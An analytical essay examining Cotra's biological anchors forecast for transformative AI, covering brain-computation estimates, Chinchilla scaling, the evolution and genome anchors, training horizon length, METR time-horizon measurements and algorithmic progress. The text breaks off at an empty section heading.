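A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person perceives in a moment must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. It can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them in turn, but 1,000 parallel units generally cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. The brain may therefore use a vast number of parallel operations on problems that a fast sequential processor could solve with little computation. Yudkowsky compares this to running a word processor on a computer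 that manages 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processors, but that would not make word processing a hard problem.

Synapses are also noisy. A few transistors can add two numbers exactly, while a network of unreliable synapses would need many more parts to do the same.

The brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation, because neurons pump thousands of ions back after each spike. Evolution has had far longer to improve neurons than to improve general intelligence, so Yudkowsky expects the brain's "software" to be wasteful too.

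The energy argument is the weakest because it concerns the energy the brain spends on each operation, which could fall a thousandfold without changing the number of operations the job requires. It supports his conclusion only as an example of how much room for improvement evolution leaves.

The argument from slow neurons is better, but it helps only if developers build systems that use long sequences of steps. The language models of 2020 barely did. GPT-3 passed each token through 96 layers, which is about as many steps as the brain takes in a moment. Reasoning models use much longer sequences because they write out their working.

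Carlsmith could accept all three points. He estimated how much computation is enough, and said that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. Yudkowsky and Cotra disagree about how likely developers are to find a way that needs much less computation in time to affect the date.

### Does engineering trail nature by a steady factor?

In contrast to Yudkowsky, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times more computation per second than the brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder. She drew partly on an eight-page document in which Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the human versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make.

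His comparison is the main reply to the objection that a machine's computing needs should have nothing to do with a brain's, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If human designs trail natural ones by a few factors of ten in many fields, however differently they work, then the gap in computing is probably similar.

Astral Codex Ten found the comparison between human technology and nature one of the most persuasive parts of the case, despite its obvious problems. Christiano's estimates span five orders of magnitude. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

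Cotra also checked her allowance against animals. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI used about as much computation per second as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as impressive. This check is very loose because the AI and the bee have no task in common on which to compare them.

In December 2025 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, returned to Christiano's comparison in a discussion under Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Shah defended biological anchors as the worst way to forecast AI apart from all the others, but called the support for a roughly constant gap very small and fragile. He listed what would make him believe in it much more:

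1. A fixed method for choosing what to measure, clear enough for someone else to repeat. It should also explain why one compares the size of a brain with the size of a network, and not the computation each spends on learning.
2. More precise estimates in place of rough guesses.
3. More pairs of natural and human-made things.
4. The same comparison for the technology of 2000 or 1950. If the gap is the same across fields at every date, progress on the chosen measures should also be about equally fast in every field.
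5. A theory of why the gap should be constant. Shah suggests that evolution and engineering both search a huge space of designs and are both far from the best possible one. How well each does might then depend mainly on how much searching it has done, whatever the field.

The fourth test might fail, since few technologies have improved as fast as solar panels. Cotra only needs the gap between human technology and nature in 2020, because she counts later improvement separately. But if engineers catch up with nature much faster in some fields than in others, the average gap is a poor guide to the gap in a field where nobody has measured it.

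*GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, makes a similar adjustment for the hardest tasks, raising Carlsmith's estimate by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. This rests on the same kind of judgement as the earlier adjustment, so it does not make that adjustment more certain.

### The Chinchilla correction

Cotra's formula also depends on the number of training attempts. Following the 2020 scaling laws, she assumed this number grows as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that the amount of data should grow in direct proportion to P, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger. Training the two models took about the same amount of computation,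 but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text.

This correction increases the computation needed to train a brain-sized model. At 20 examples per parameter, a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs 6×10^15 examples, about 270 times more than Cotra's median implies. If each example still takes 32 seconds of the model's time, the short-horizon total rises from 7×10^30 to 2×10^33 FLOP, which means a delay of at least six years.

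A model that learns purely by predicting text gets a signal from every token, though, and a person reads a token in about a quarter of a second. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the cost would be:

6 × 3×10^14 × 6×10^15 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

That is the same as Cotra's original median, so the correction delays the forecast only if the model has to learn from attempts longer than a token.

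The same result also suggests that a model need not be as large as a brain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

Error = 1.69 + 406 / P^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second comes from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little data.

A person who read four words a second without stopping for 32 years would read about 4 billion words. For a network with 3×10^14 parameters trained on that much text, the formula gives an error of 0.84 from too little data and only 0.005 from too few parameters. A network with one billion parameters would reach the same total error with about seven times as much text.

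The imbalance has a plausible biological explanation. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in more each second, so natural selection would have favored large brains that get the most from limited data. Developers can add data more easily, at least until the supply runs short.

The example also shows how poorly the formula describes people. A billion-parameter model trained on 27 billion tokens is far less capable than an adult. People also learn by seeing and handling things, and teachers order their lessons sensibly. A larger network also learns more from each new example, which matters in jobs that keep changing. The Chinchilla result makes a smaller-than-brain model more plausible but doesn't establish how much smaller it could be.

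### Today's models beside the brain

The table compares language models with the brain and with the model Cotra imagined. The third column is based on the assumption that a language model performs two FLOP per parameter for each token and reads four tokens a second. Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The fourth row is for a hypothetical model trained with 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.

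| | Parameters or synapses | FLOP per second at reading speed | FLOP for training or learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2×10^11 | 10^12 | 3×10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 4×10^11 | 3×10^12 | 4×10^25 |
| Human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^24 by age 32 |
| Hypothetical model | 3×10^12 | 2×10^13 | 10^27 |
| Cotra's short-horizon model | 3×10^14 | 10^16 | 10^31 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but their training budgets limit how large the models can sensibly be. Under the 20-token rule, the best model size grows only as the square root of the budget. Even a training run of 10^29 FLOP would produce a model that uses less computation per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Some recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and only those parameters add to the computation.

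Claude is a model of this kind, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At least for mathematics and programming, Cotra's tenfold allowance seems to be in the wrong direction, and a network can do expert work with less computation per second than a brain. The comparison depends on counting a token as a quarter of a second of human thought. A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens on one problem, so its total computation on that problem can exceed a person's. Success in mathematics also doesn't settle how large a model has to be for physical work, which animals evolved to do over hundreds of millions of years.

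### A lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child. Its raw estimate of the training computation needed is 10^24 FLOP, about what a human brain does by the age of 32. That estimate has already proved too low. *GATE* estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP, and estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, exceed 10^26. Neither model was transformative, though they used about ten times and more than a hundred times the raw estimate.

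Cotra had other reasons for multiplying the raw figure by 1,000 besides the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on. One was how much training game-playing systems needed. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's Dota video game system on about 200. Another was that babies are born with a head start. Evolution may have given them a feel for faces, the structure of language, and how solid objects behave. A machine without these abilities needs extra training to acquire them, unless its designers find a way to build them in.

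The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It holds 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Even if the whole genome described the brain, that would be less than one bit for every 16,000 synapses. But the genome could hold a plan for the brain's wiring and some good rules for learning, which could still enormously reduce the experience a baby needs.

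After the adjustments described earlier, the anchor's median was 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, the median has since fallen to between 1×10^27 and 3×10^27 FLOP. That is not far above the largest training runs so far, so training runs in the next few years will test the anchor.

### A genome's worth of parameters

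The genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched through genomes, which are short sets of instructions for growing brains, rather than through all possible brains. If researchers could do the same, they would have to find fewer than a billion numbers instead of hundreds of trillions.

Cotra assumes attempts that last between one and 32 years, about as long as an animal generation, with an average of about five years, or 1.7×10^8 seconds. At 10^16 FLOP per second, with one attempt for each of the genome's 7.5×10^8 bytes, the sum is:

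10^16 × 1.7×10^8 × 7.5×10^8 ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Her median is three times higher. Chinchilla's change to the exponent matters less here than for a brain-sized network, because there are far fewer parameters.

Astral Codex Ten objects that genome size has little to do with ability. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and much of the human genome concerns organs such as the kidneys. A genome also has to grow into a brain before its ability can be tested, and evolution lasted long enough for that to happen.

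Cotra also had doubts about the genome anchor. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, while the network this anchor assumes would perform millions. Nobody knew how to design such a network, or whether existing training methods would work on it.

She also proposed a test. Mice have genomes about as large as ours. If genome size determines how much computation learning to learn takes, then training a model with a tenth of a mouse's computing power to pick up new video games within about an hour should take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5×10^8, or about 3×10^23 FLOP, and cost a few million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build such systems, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor. She still gave it a 10 per cent weight, mainly as a rough guide to how many long attempts an ordinary network might need if most of its training could consist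 of short ones.

### Adding up evolution

Written out in full, Cotra's sum for evolution is:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The first two numbers come from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. At one FLOP per synapse per second, that is roughly 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm and 10^25 for all of them. Neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 2×10^16 seconds. Rounding this up to a billion years would give a total of 3×10^41 FLOP, and the increase from rounding is small compared with the other uncertainties.

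The brains of today's seven or eight billion people together perform about 7×10^24 FLOP per second, which is surprisingly close to the nematodes' total. But before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, whose brains together performed at most 10^22 FLOP per second, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Humans have also existed for only a tiny part of the period, so almost all the computation in the sum comes from worms and similar animals.

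It seems odd to include the nervous activity of worms in the computation needed to evolve human intelligence, especially since living nematodes are our distant cousins and not our ancestors, but leaving them out changes the total less than one might expect. Shulman and Bostrom count mainly insect neurons. They assume that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly and add a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's estimate for worms works out to about 30 FLOP per second per neuron. At that rate, the total would be 3×10^42 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insect neurons is deliberately high, because they think most insects may have only a few thousand. With 3,000 neurons per insect and no other animals, the total falls to 10^40 FLOP.

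The computing needed to simulate each neuron matters much more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning evolution within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. Over the year, that comes to 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects other totals from later essays. Ege Erdil's often-quoted estimate of 10^45 starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and assumes that computation is as efficient as Landauer's principle allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead use the efficiency of the human body or brain and get 2×10^40 or 6×10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure.

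### Is evolution an upper limit?

People often treat 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling, reasoning that evolution was a blind search and that engineers with the same amount of computation should be able to do as well. There are good reasons to think they would need less. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune defences against parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their surroundings could support, rather than as small as an efficient search would allow. Shulman and Bostrom think better methods could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but see no way to tell which.

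Cotra did not lower her estimate to reflect this. She had also left out some computation, such as the chemistry inside animals with hardly any neurons, and she treated the omissions as offsetting each other.

She counted only nervous systems, but a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. How much this adds depends on how detailed the environment must be. Suppose simulating it may use as much computation as simulating the animals, 10^25 FLOP per second. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5×10^14 square metres, that is 2×10^12 FLOP per second for every square ten metres on a side. A single graphics card can do about that much, which is enough for a fairly detailed video game. But divided among nematodes, it is only 10^4 FLOP per second each, far too little to model the soil around them. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the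 whole Earth molecule by molecule.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward reasoning directly and leave out most of the physics. For a model that learns from text, code or mathematics, simulating the environment takes almost no computing. The objection therefore has only a limited effect on Cotra's estimate, unless intelligence can only arise in something like the natural world.

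The more serious challenge to the ceiling is that intelligent life may have evolved on Earth by luck. Whether it arises on most planets that have any life or on one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where it happened. The fact that evolution produced us with 10^41 FLOP therefore does not show that another run of the same size would succeed. An estimate of the expected computation would have to include all the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligent life.

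How much a forecaster should worry that intelligence evolved through extreme luck depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. One view, the self-indication assumption, favours theories that imply more observers. Intelligent life is far more common if it evolves easily, so this view makes extreme luck very unlikely with almost no need for other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find that too convenient. Under the main rival view, the self-sampling assumption, our own existence is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to rely on other evidence.

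Some of that evidence is reassuring, because complex learning evolved several times on Earth and so was probably not an extraordinary fluke. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses independently developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also developed complex learning separately from us.

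The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many unlikely steps intelligence required. If it required many steps that would each normally take much longer than the life of a planet, then on the rare planets where all of them happened, they would be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of that period. The Earth is nearly 5 billion years old and should stay habitable for about another billion, which fits around five such steps but not dozens. Our line split from the chimpanzees' only about 6 million years ago, so the growth of the human brain since then probably did not involve such a step.

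This does not rule out earlier luck. The first nervous system may have been extremely improbable, as may some hidden feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses. Developers do not have to repeat those steps if they start from working neural networks, so luck before the first neurons matters less to the forecast than luck afterwards.

Ahuja and Schmidt cite another estimate from Erdil, that the selection effect could raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. That would barely change Cotra's median. The anchor has a weight of 10 per cent and gave about even odds of transformative AI by 2100, so moving its forecast entirely past 2100 would lower the overall probability for that year by about five percentage points. The increase matters more to anyone who relies on evolution alone to argue that transformative AI will probably arrive this century.

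## How long each training attempt must be, and whether hard tasks can be split up

In the three horizon anchors, the compute needed to train a network depends not only on its size but also on the effective horizon length, which is how much processing the model does for each useful signal. According to Karnofsky, Cotra's technical reviewers found her treatment of horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis.

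Training cost rises in proportion to the length of each attempt. If a model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a million one-second attempts take 10^22 FLOP, which costs $100,000 at Cotra's 2020 price. A million week-long attempts take 6×10^27 FLOP and cost $60 billion.

The short- and long-horizon anchors differ only in how long each training attempt must be. The median attempt is a million times longer in the long-horizon anchor, and after Cotra combined her full probability distributions, the median training compute requirement was about ten million times higher. At her growth rates, closing that gap takes about 25 years.

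AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives her exact definition as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. This can differ greatly from the length of the task. Reading a novel takes many hours, but a model that predicts text gets a signal from every word. A one-second decision can have a long effective horizon if luck mostly determines the result, because the model needs many tries to tell a better strategy from a lucky one.

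By Cotra's figures, a game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre long-term strategy hardly mattered.

### Writing an essay one sentence at a time

Karnofsky uses essay writing to illustrate how a long task can be split into short ones. A developer could give a model a million tries at writing whole essays, or a million tries at reading a partly finished essay and writing a good next sentence. A model that learned the second task well could write a whole essay by repeating it. If a person needs 50 minutes to write a 100-sentence essay, each attempt at a sentence is 100 times shorter than an attempt at the whole essay.

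The method works only if a person or program can recognise a good next sentence. This is easy for grammar and style but harder for argument, because a sentence can read well and still commit the essay to reasoning that fails two pages later. The forecast therefore depends on whether the most important work, including scientific research, can be divided into steps whose quality can be judged at the time.

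Cotra thought a good deal of ordinary work could be split up. She guessed that models trained on short attempts, with methods close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of human labour. In customer service, for example, a call lasts a few minutes, but most of what a model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

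### The case for long attempts

Cotra expected long attempts mainly because people learn new skills from little experience and neural networks do not. A model that replaced workers across the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs, and one that did science would have to master ideas absent from its training data. Over decades of use, standard training methods had not become much better at learning from little experience, so she doubted that researchers would soon design one as efficient as human learning.

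The alternative is meta-learning, in which ordinary training searches for a network that has its own, better way of learning. To compare two such networks, a developer has to let each one learn something. If the skill takes a month to master, each comparison takes about a month of the model's time. The same was true of natural selection, so Cotra's default length for a machine's training attempt was an animal generation, which is months or years.

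She estimated that training even a video-game learner with a tenth of a mouse's computing power would take 2×10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million if it were an ordinary network. This could explain why nobody had built one.

Some goals also give no reliable feedback until the end. A founder, for example, may not know for years whether a company was a good idea. Cotra imagined training a model on such goals by letting many copies compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for years of their own time. Another option was to let a model spend a few years of its own time on a theorem or a novel and then have a person judge the result. In either case, the model would have to run much faster than a human thinks, or training would take too long.

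### How short attempts might be enough

Cotra gave reasons to doubt her own default. Several of them describe what developers later did:

- People can judge an action before its consequences arrive. Adults praise a child for doing homework, although the benefits come years later, and human raters can reward a model in the same way.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Developers can then train it to produce the result of the whole chain directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way.
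- A skill learned on small problems may carry over to large ones. A network that has really learned addition should be able to add numbers longer than any it has practised on.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple, so that a few long examples are enough.
- Some valuable work comes in episodes of hours or days. A venture capitalist assesses one company and then another.
- The model may have to act only at the start of an attempt. Waiting for the consequences costs little if simulating the world is cheaper than running the model.

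The fourth reason has a simple mathematical form. Cotra considers a training run with N attempts that last one time step and M attempts that last 10,000. The average length is:

H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a billion short attempts and a thousand long ones, H is 1.01, so the long attempts add about 1 per cent to the training compute. If one attempt in a hundred has to be long, H is about 101 and the long attempts use nearly all the compute.

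She also tried a model in which a fraction q of the attempts have the shortest length, a fraction q of the remainder are ten times longer, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. There were no data on transformative models to help choose between these values. She began the project expecting long attempts to account for most of the cost of training, but by the end she was very unsure.

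An Epoch AI researcher later looked for better evidence and found little. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that the length of a task's feedback loop predicts the computation needed to learn it. Balancing a pole gives feedback within a second, while running a company may give it only after months or years, so learning to run a company would take up to 100 million times more computation. Theory gives this some support, because in reinforcement learning the signals from longer tasks are noisier and a model needs proportionally more samples. But developers can do most of the training on short tasks, and even experienced laboratories had mismeasured the simpler scaling laws. The researcher concluded that nobody could estimate horizon lengths well enough to improve on Cotra's broad guess, but leaned towards shorter ones.

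In experiments on small artificial problems, the number of samples needed was the sum of two parts, one that did not depend on the horizon and one that grew in proportion to it. This suggests that multiplying the whole training requirement by the horizon, as Cotra's formula does, would give too high a figure. However, the experiments did not include tasks with rare rewards, which would raise the requirement again.

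### A trillion times more computing power

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who worked on AI forecasting, tried to make Cotra's large numbers easier to imagine. His *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* supposes that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016. A project like AlphaStar could then use 10^35 FLOP. He describes five things that researchers might build by the end of 2020:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam store, then on predicting text, images and video from the whole internet.
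- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters. People build a library of prompts for it that split up questions, search the web, check facts and combine the answers. The model calls these functions, and copies of itself, to carry out large projects.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. By Cotra's estimate this takes 10^41 FLOP, so the designers have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for example by making food depend on solving puzzles.
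- Skunkworks designs engines and other machines by simulating thousands of variants in great detail and improving the best ones.
- Neuromorph simulates a brain from an incomplete scan, fills the gaps with plausible guesses, and tries some ten billion variations for a simulated year each.

Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 90 per cent chance of appearing in this world. Cotra's distribution implied roughly 50 per cent, because her median requirement was close to 10^35 FLOP. He calculated that even a reader who put the chance at 80 per cent should move Cotra's median date about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

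His scenarios are most useful against the long-horizon anchor, because anyone who thinks 10^38 FLOP is needed has to explain why all five projects would fail with a thousandth of that. But he mostly describes ways to use the computation, and a sceptic can accept that all of them are possible and still doubt that they would produce transformative AI. The projects' chances of success are also not independent. If large networks cannot learn to plan from games and text, OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both fail.

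Amp(GPT-7) is closest to what developers later built. Today's AI agents split up a job, search, write and run programs, and hand subtasks to other copies of the model. Their models were trained on perhaps a hundred-millionth of the computation Kokotajlo allowed.

### Cotra's move towards short attempts

By 2022 Cotra also expected shorter attempts, although she had seen little evidence that meta-learning now took little compute. Language models could pick up patterns from a few examples, but only ones that a person would also see immediately.

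She had changed her mind about what the first transformative models would need. If they only had to speed up AI research, they could do so by writing code and running experiments close to what they had seen in training, and learn unfamiliar skills efficiently later. Programming suited this approach because there was a lot of code to learn from and most of the thinking behind a program shows in its text, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and failed work behind the experiment.

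She therefore added an anchor for "GPT-N", a language model enlarged to about the size of a brain. Its effective horizon is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in the original short-horizon anchor. With the inputs used earlier in this report, the shorter horizon cuts the training requirement from 7×10^30 to 2×10^29 FLOP, although the Chinchilla correction raises it again to about 10^31. The anchor allows for reinforcement learning after training on text prediction, provided the reinforcement learning needs far fewer examples.

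### Prediction first, rewards afterwards

Developers have largely followed the GPT-N recipe. They first train a model to predict the next token in text. They then train it on problems in programming, mathematics and other subjects, where it writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the result passes a program's check or a human rater approves it. AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that about 90 per cent of training was next-token prediction, 9 per cent was simple coding problems and short essays, and 1 per cent was everything else.

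The second stage extracts little information from a lot of work. If a model passes a test with probability p, the result tells it on average this many bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred tries. A 10,000-token attempt therefore provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, while text prediction can provide a bit or more per token. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning gives leading models between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than prediction does. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because a million-token attempt still ends in a single pass or fail.

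Ord's argument revives the case for long attempts in a new form. The best answer is that the two kinds of information differ in value. Much of what a model learns from web text concerns the choice between near-synonyms or the habits of particular writers, while one bit about whether a program works is directly relevant to the task. A model that already knows how to program may need only a modest number of such bits to learn to use that knowledge over a long task. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by grading its parts separately, or by training the model to imitate successful attempts.

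The compute needed for long attempts depends heavily on their number. The hypothetical model from the earlier table has 3×10^12 parameters and a training budget of 10^27 FLOP. Generating a million attempts of a million tokens each, and learning from them, would take roughly 2.4×10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 per cent of that budget. A trillion such attempts would take 24,000 times the budget. Cotra's formula requires tens of trillions of attempts for a brain-sized model and assumes they all have the same average length. If a million long attempts are enough after less compute-intensive training on text, they add little to the total compute.

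Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) offers some evidence that few long training attempts are needed. It says developers generally cannot afford to run reinforcement learning on tasks as large as those people now give to AI systems, but skills learned on smaller tasks may carry over without much difficulty. AI systems do succeed at very large software tasks, so some skills must carry over.

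### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how AI copes with long tasks come from METR. In a study released in March 2025, its researchers gave AI systems about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. They timed skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on many of the same tasks, and estimated the time for others. They then fitted a curve to each system's results, which can be written as:

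Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the system's METR time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

These are some of the estimates since then, with the earlier ones for comparison. Most are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

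| Model | Year | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours |

The growth has sped up from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The essay predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. At that point, Ord's inefficiency would start to matter.

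The individual time horizons are very imprecise. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

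However, equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within this easier range.

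One of the study's main authors warned in January 2026 that people infer too much from its results. The horizon measures how much human labour a system can replace, not how long it can work alone, and systems usually finish much faster than people do. A system that succeeds half the time is also no use for jobs that need 98 per cent reliability. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, according to METR, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

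Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the software figures overstate AI's abilities. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that systems manage much shorter tasks in everyday research work than METR's trend suggests. The length of task that systems inside OpenAI could complete with 80 per cent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on that trend predicted.

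The error seems to be in the opposite direction for work that is easy to check. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that the best systems had horizons between a month and several years on such software tasks. In two trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after a person spent an hour or two writing instructions, although the code was poor. The systems wrote tests, ran them, fixed what failed and repeated this many times, so no single mistake ruined the project.

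### Why a long METR horizon does not imply long training attempts

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective says these results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is progressing through those that take hours. The conclusion doesn't follow, because METR's time horizon measures how much human work a finished model can replace, while Cotra's effective horizon length is how much thinking a model does in training for each useful signal.

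A model can have a long METR horizon even if its effective horizon is very short. Suppose it trains on 10^13 tokens of text, each counted as a quarter of a second of reading, and then makes 10 million attempts at problems, each 10,000 tokens long. Each attempt lasts about 40 minutes at the same rate, but the average horizon over all of training rises only from 0.25 to 0.2525 seconds. If the model can then do a day's work by planning, testing and correcting itself, it can do so after training with an effective horizon of about a quarter of a second.

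Conversely, a model might train on attempts that last for hours and still fail at a task that takes a person two minutes, such as making coffee, because it cannot see well enough.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 experiment in which OpenAI's model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, so an eight-hour job would divide into 12 to 32 pieces, each short enough for the model to do in one go. The tests used puzzles and similar problems, so this division is only a rough guide to real work, but it shows how a model could do a long task in short steps without having practised one of that length.

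The short-horizon anchor predicts that about 10^31 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. It remains untested because developers have not trained any model with close to that much computation. Only a failure at that scale would count strongly against it. On Cotra's original growth rates, that much computation becomes affordable around 2036, about nine years before the amount the medium-horizon anchor requires.

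The two horizons are still loosely connected. AI Futures Project suggests that AI struggles with long projects partly because it practises so few of them, and METR's researchers thought that training models to act over many steps might explain the faster growth since 2024. Practice on longer tasks probably helps, but METR's data cannot show how much a model needs.

### Work that gives feedback slowly

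The case for long attempts is now strongest for work that requires judgement. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Their results were mixed (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

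Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. Redwood Research also found that AI systems had poor judgement in many fields, and that their judgement was improving more slowly than their other abilities. One explanation it considers is that models learn judgement mainly by predicting text, unless developers train it directly in that field. If so, models can acquire judgement without long training attempts, though more slowly.

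If models do need long attempts to acquire it, the effect on the forecast depends on what share of training attempts must be long, because Cotra averages over all of them. If 1 per cent had to last a year, the effective horizon would be nearly four days, which is within her medium range. If one in a million did, the horizon would rise by only about 30 seconds, and the short-horizon anchor would still apply.

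## Cheaper training methods

Cotra's calculation includes algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed for training, but she greatly underestimated it. Scott Alexander, in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, considers this the main reason her forecast date was too late.

Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same level of performance. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A project with ten times the FLOP of an earlier one and methods three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

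Because the gains compound, a small error in the assumed yearly rate grows large over time. A forecaster who assumes 1.3× a year when the true rate is 1.4× will be off by a factor of nine after 30 years. If the true rate is 3×, the forecast will be off by a factor of about 4,000 after 10 years.

### One image task

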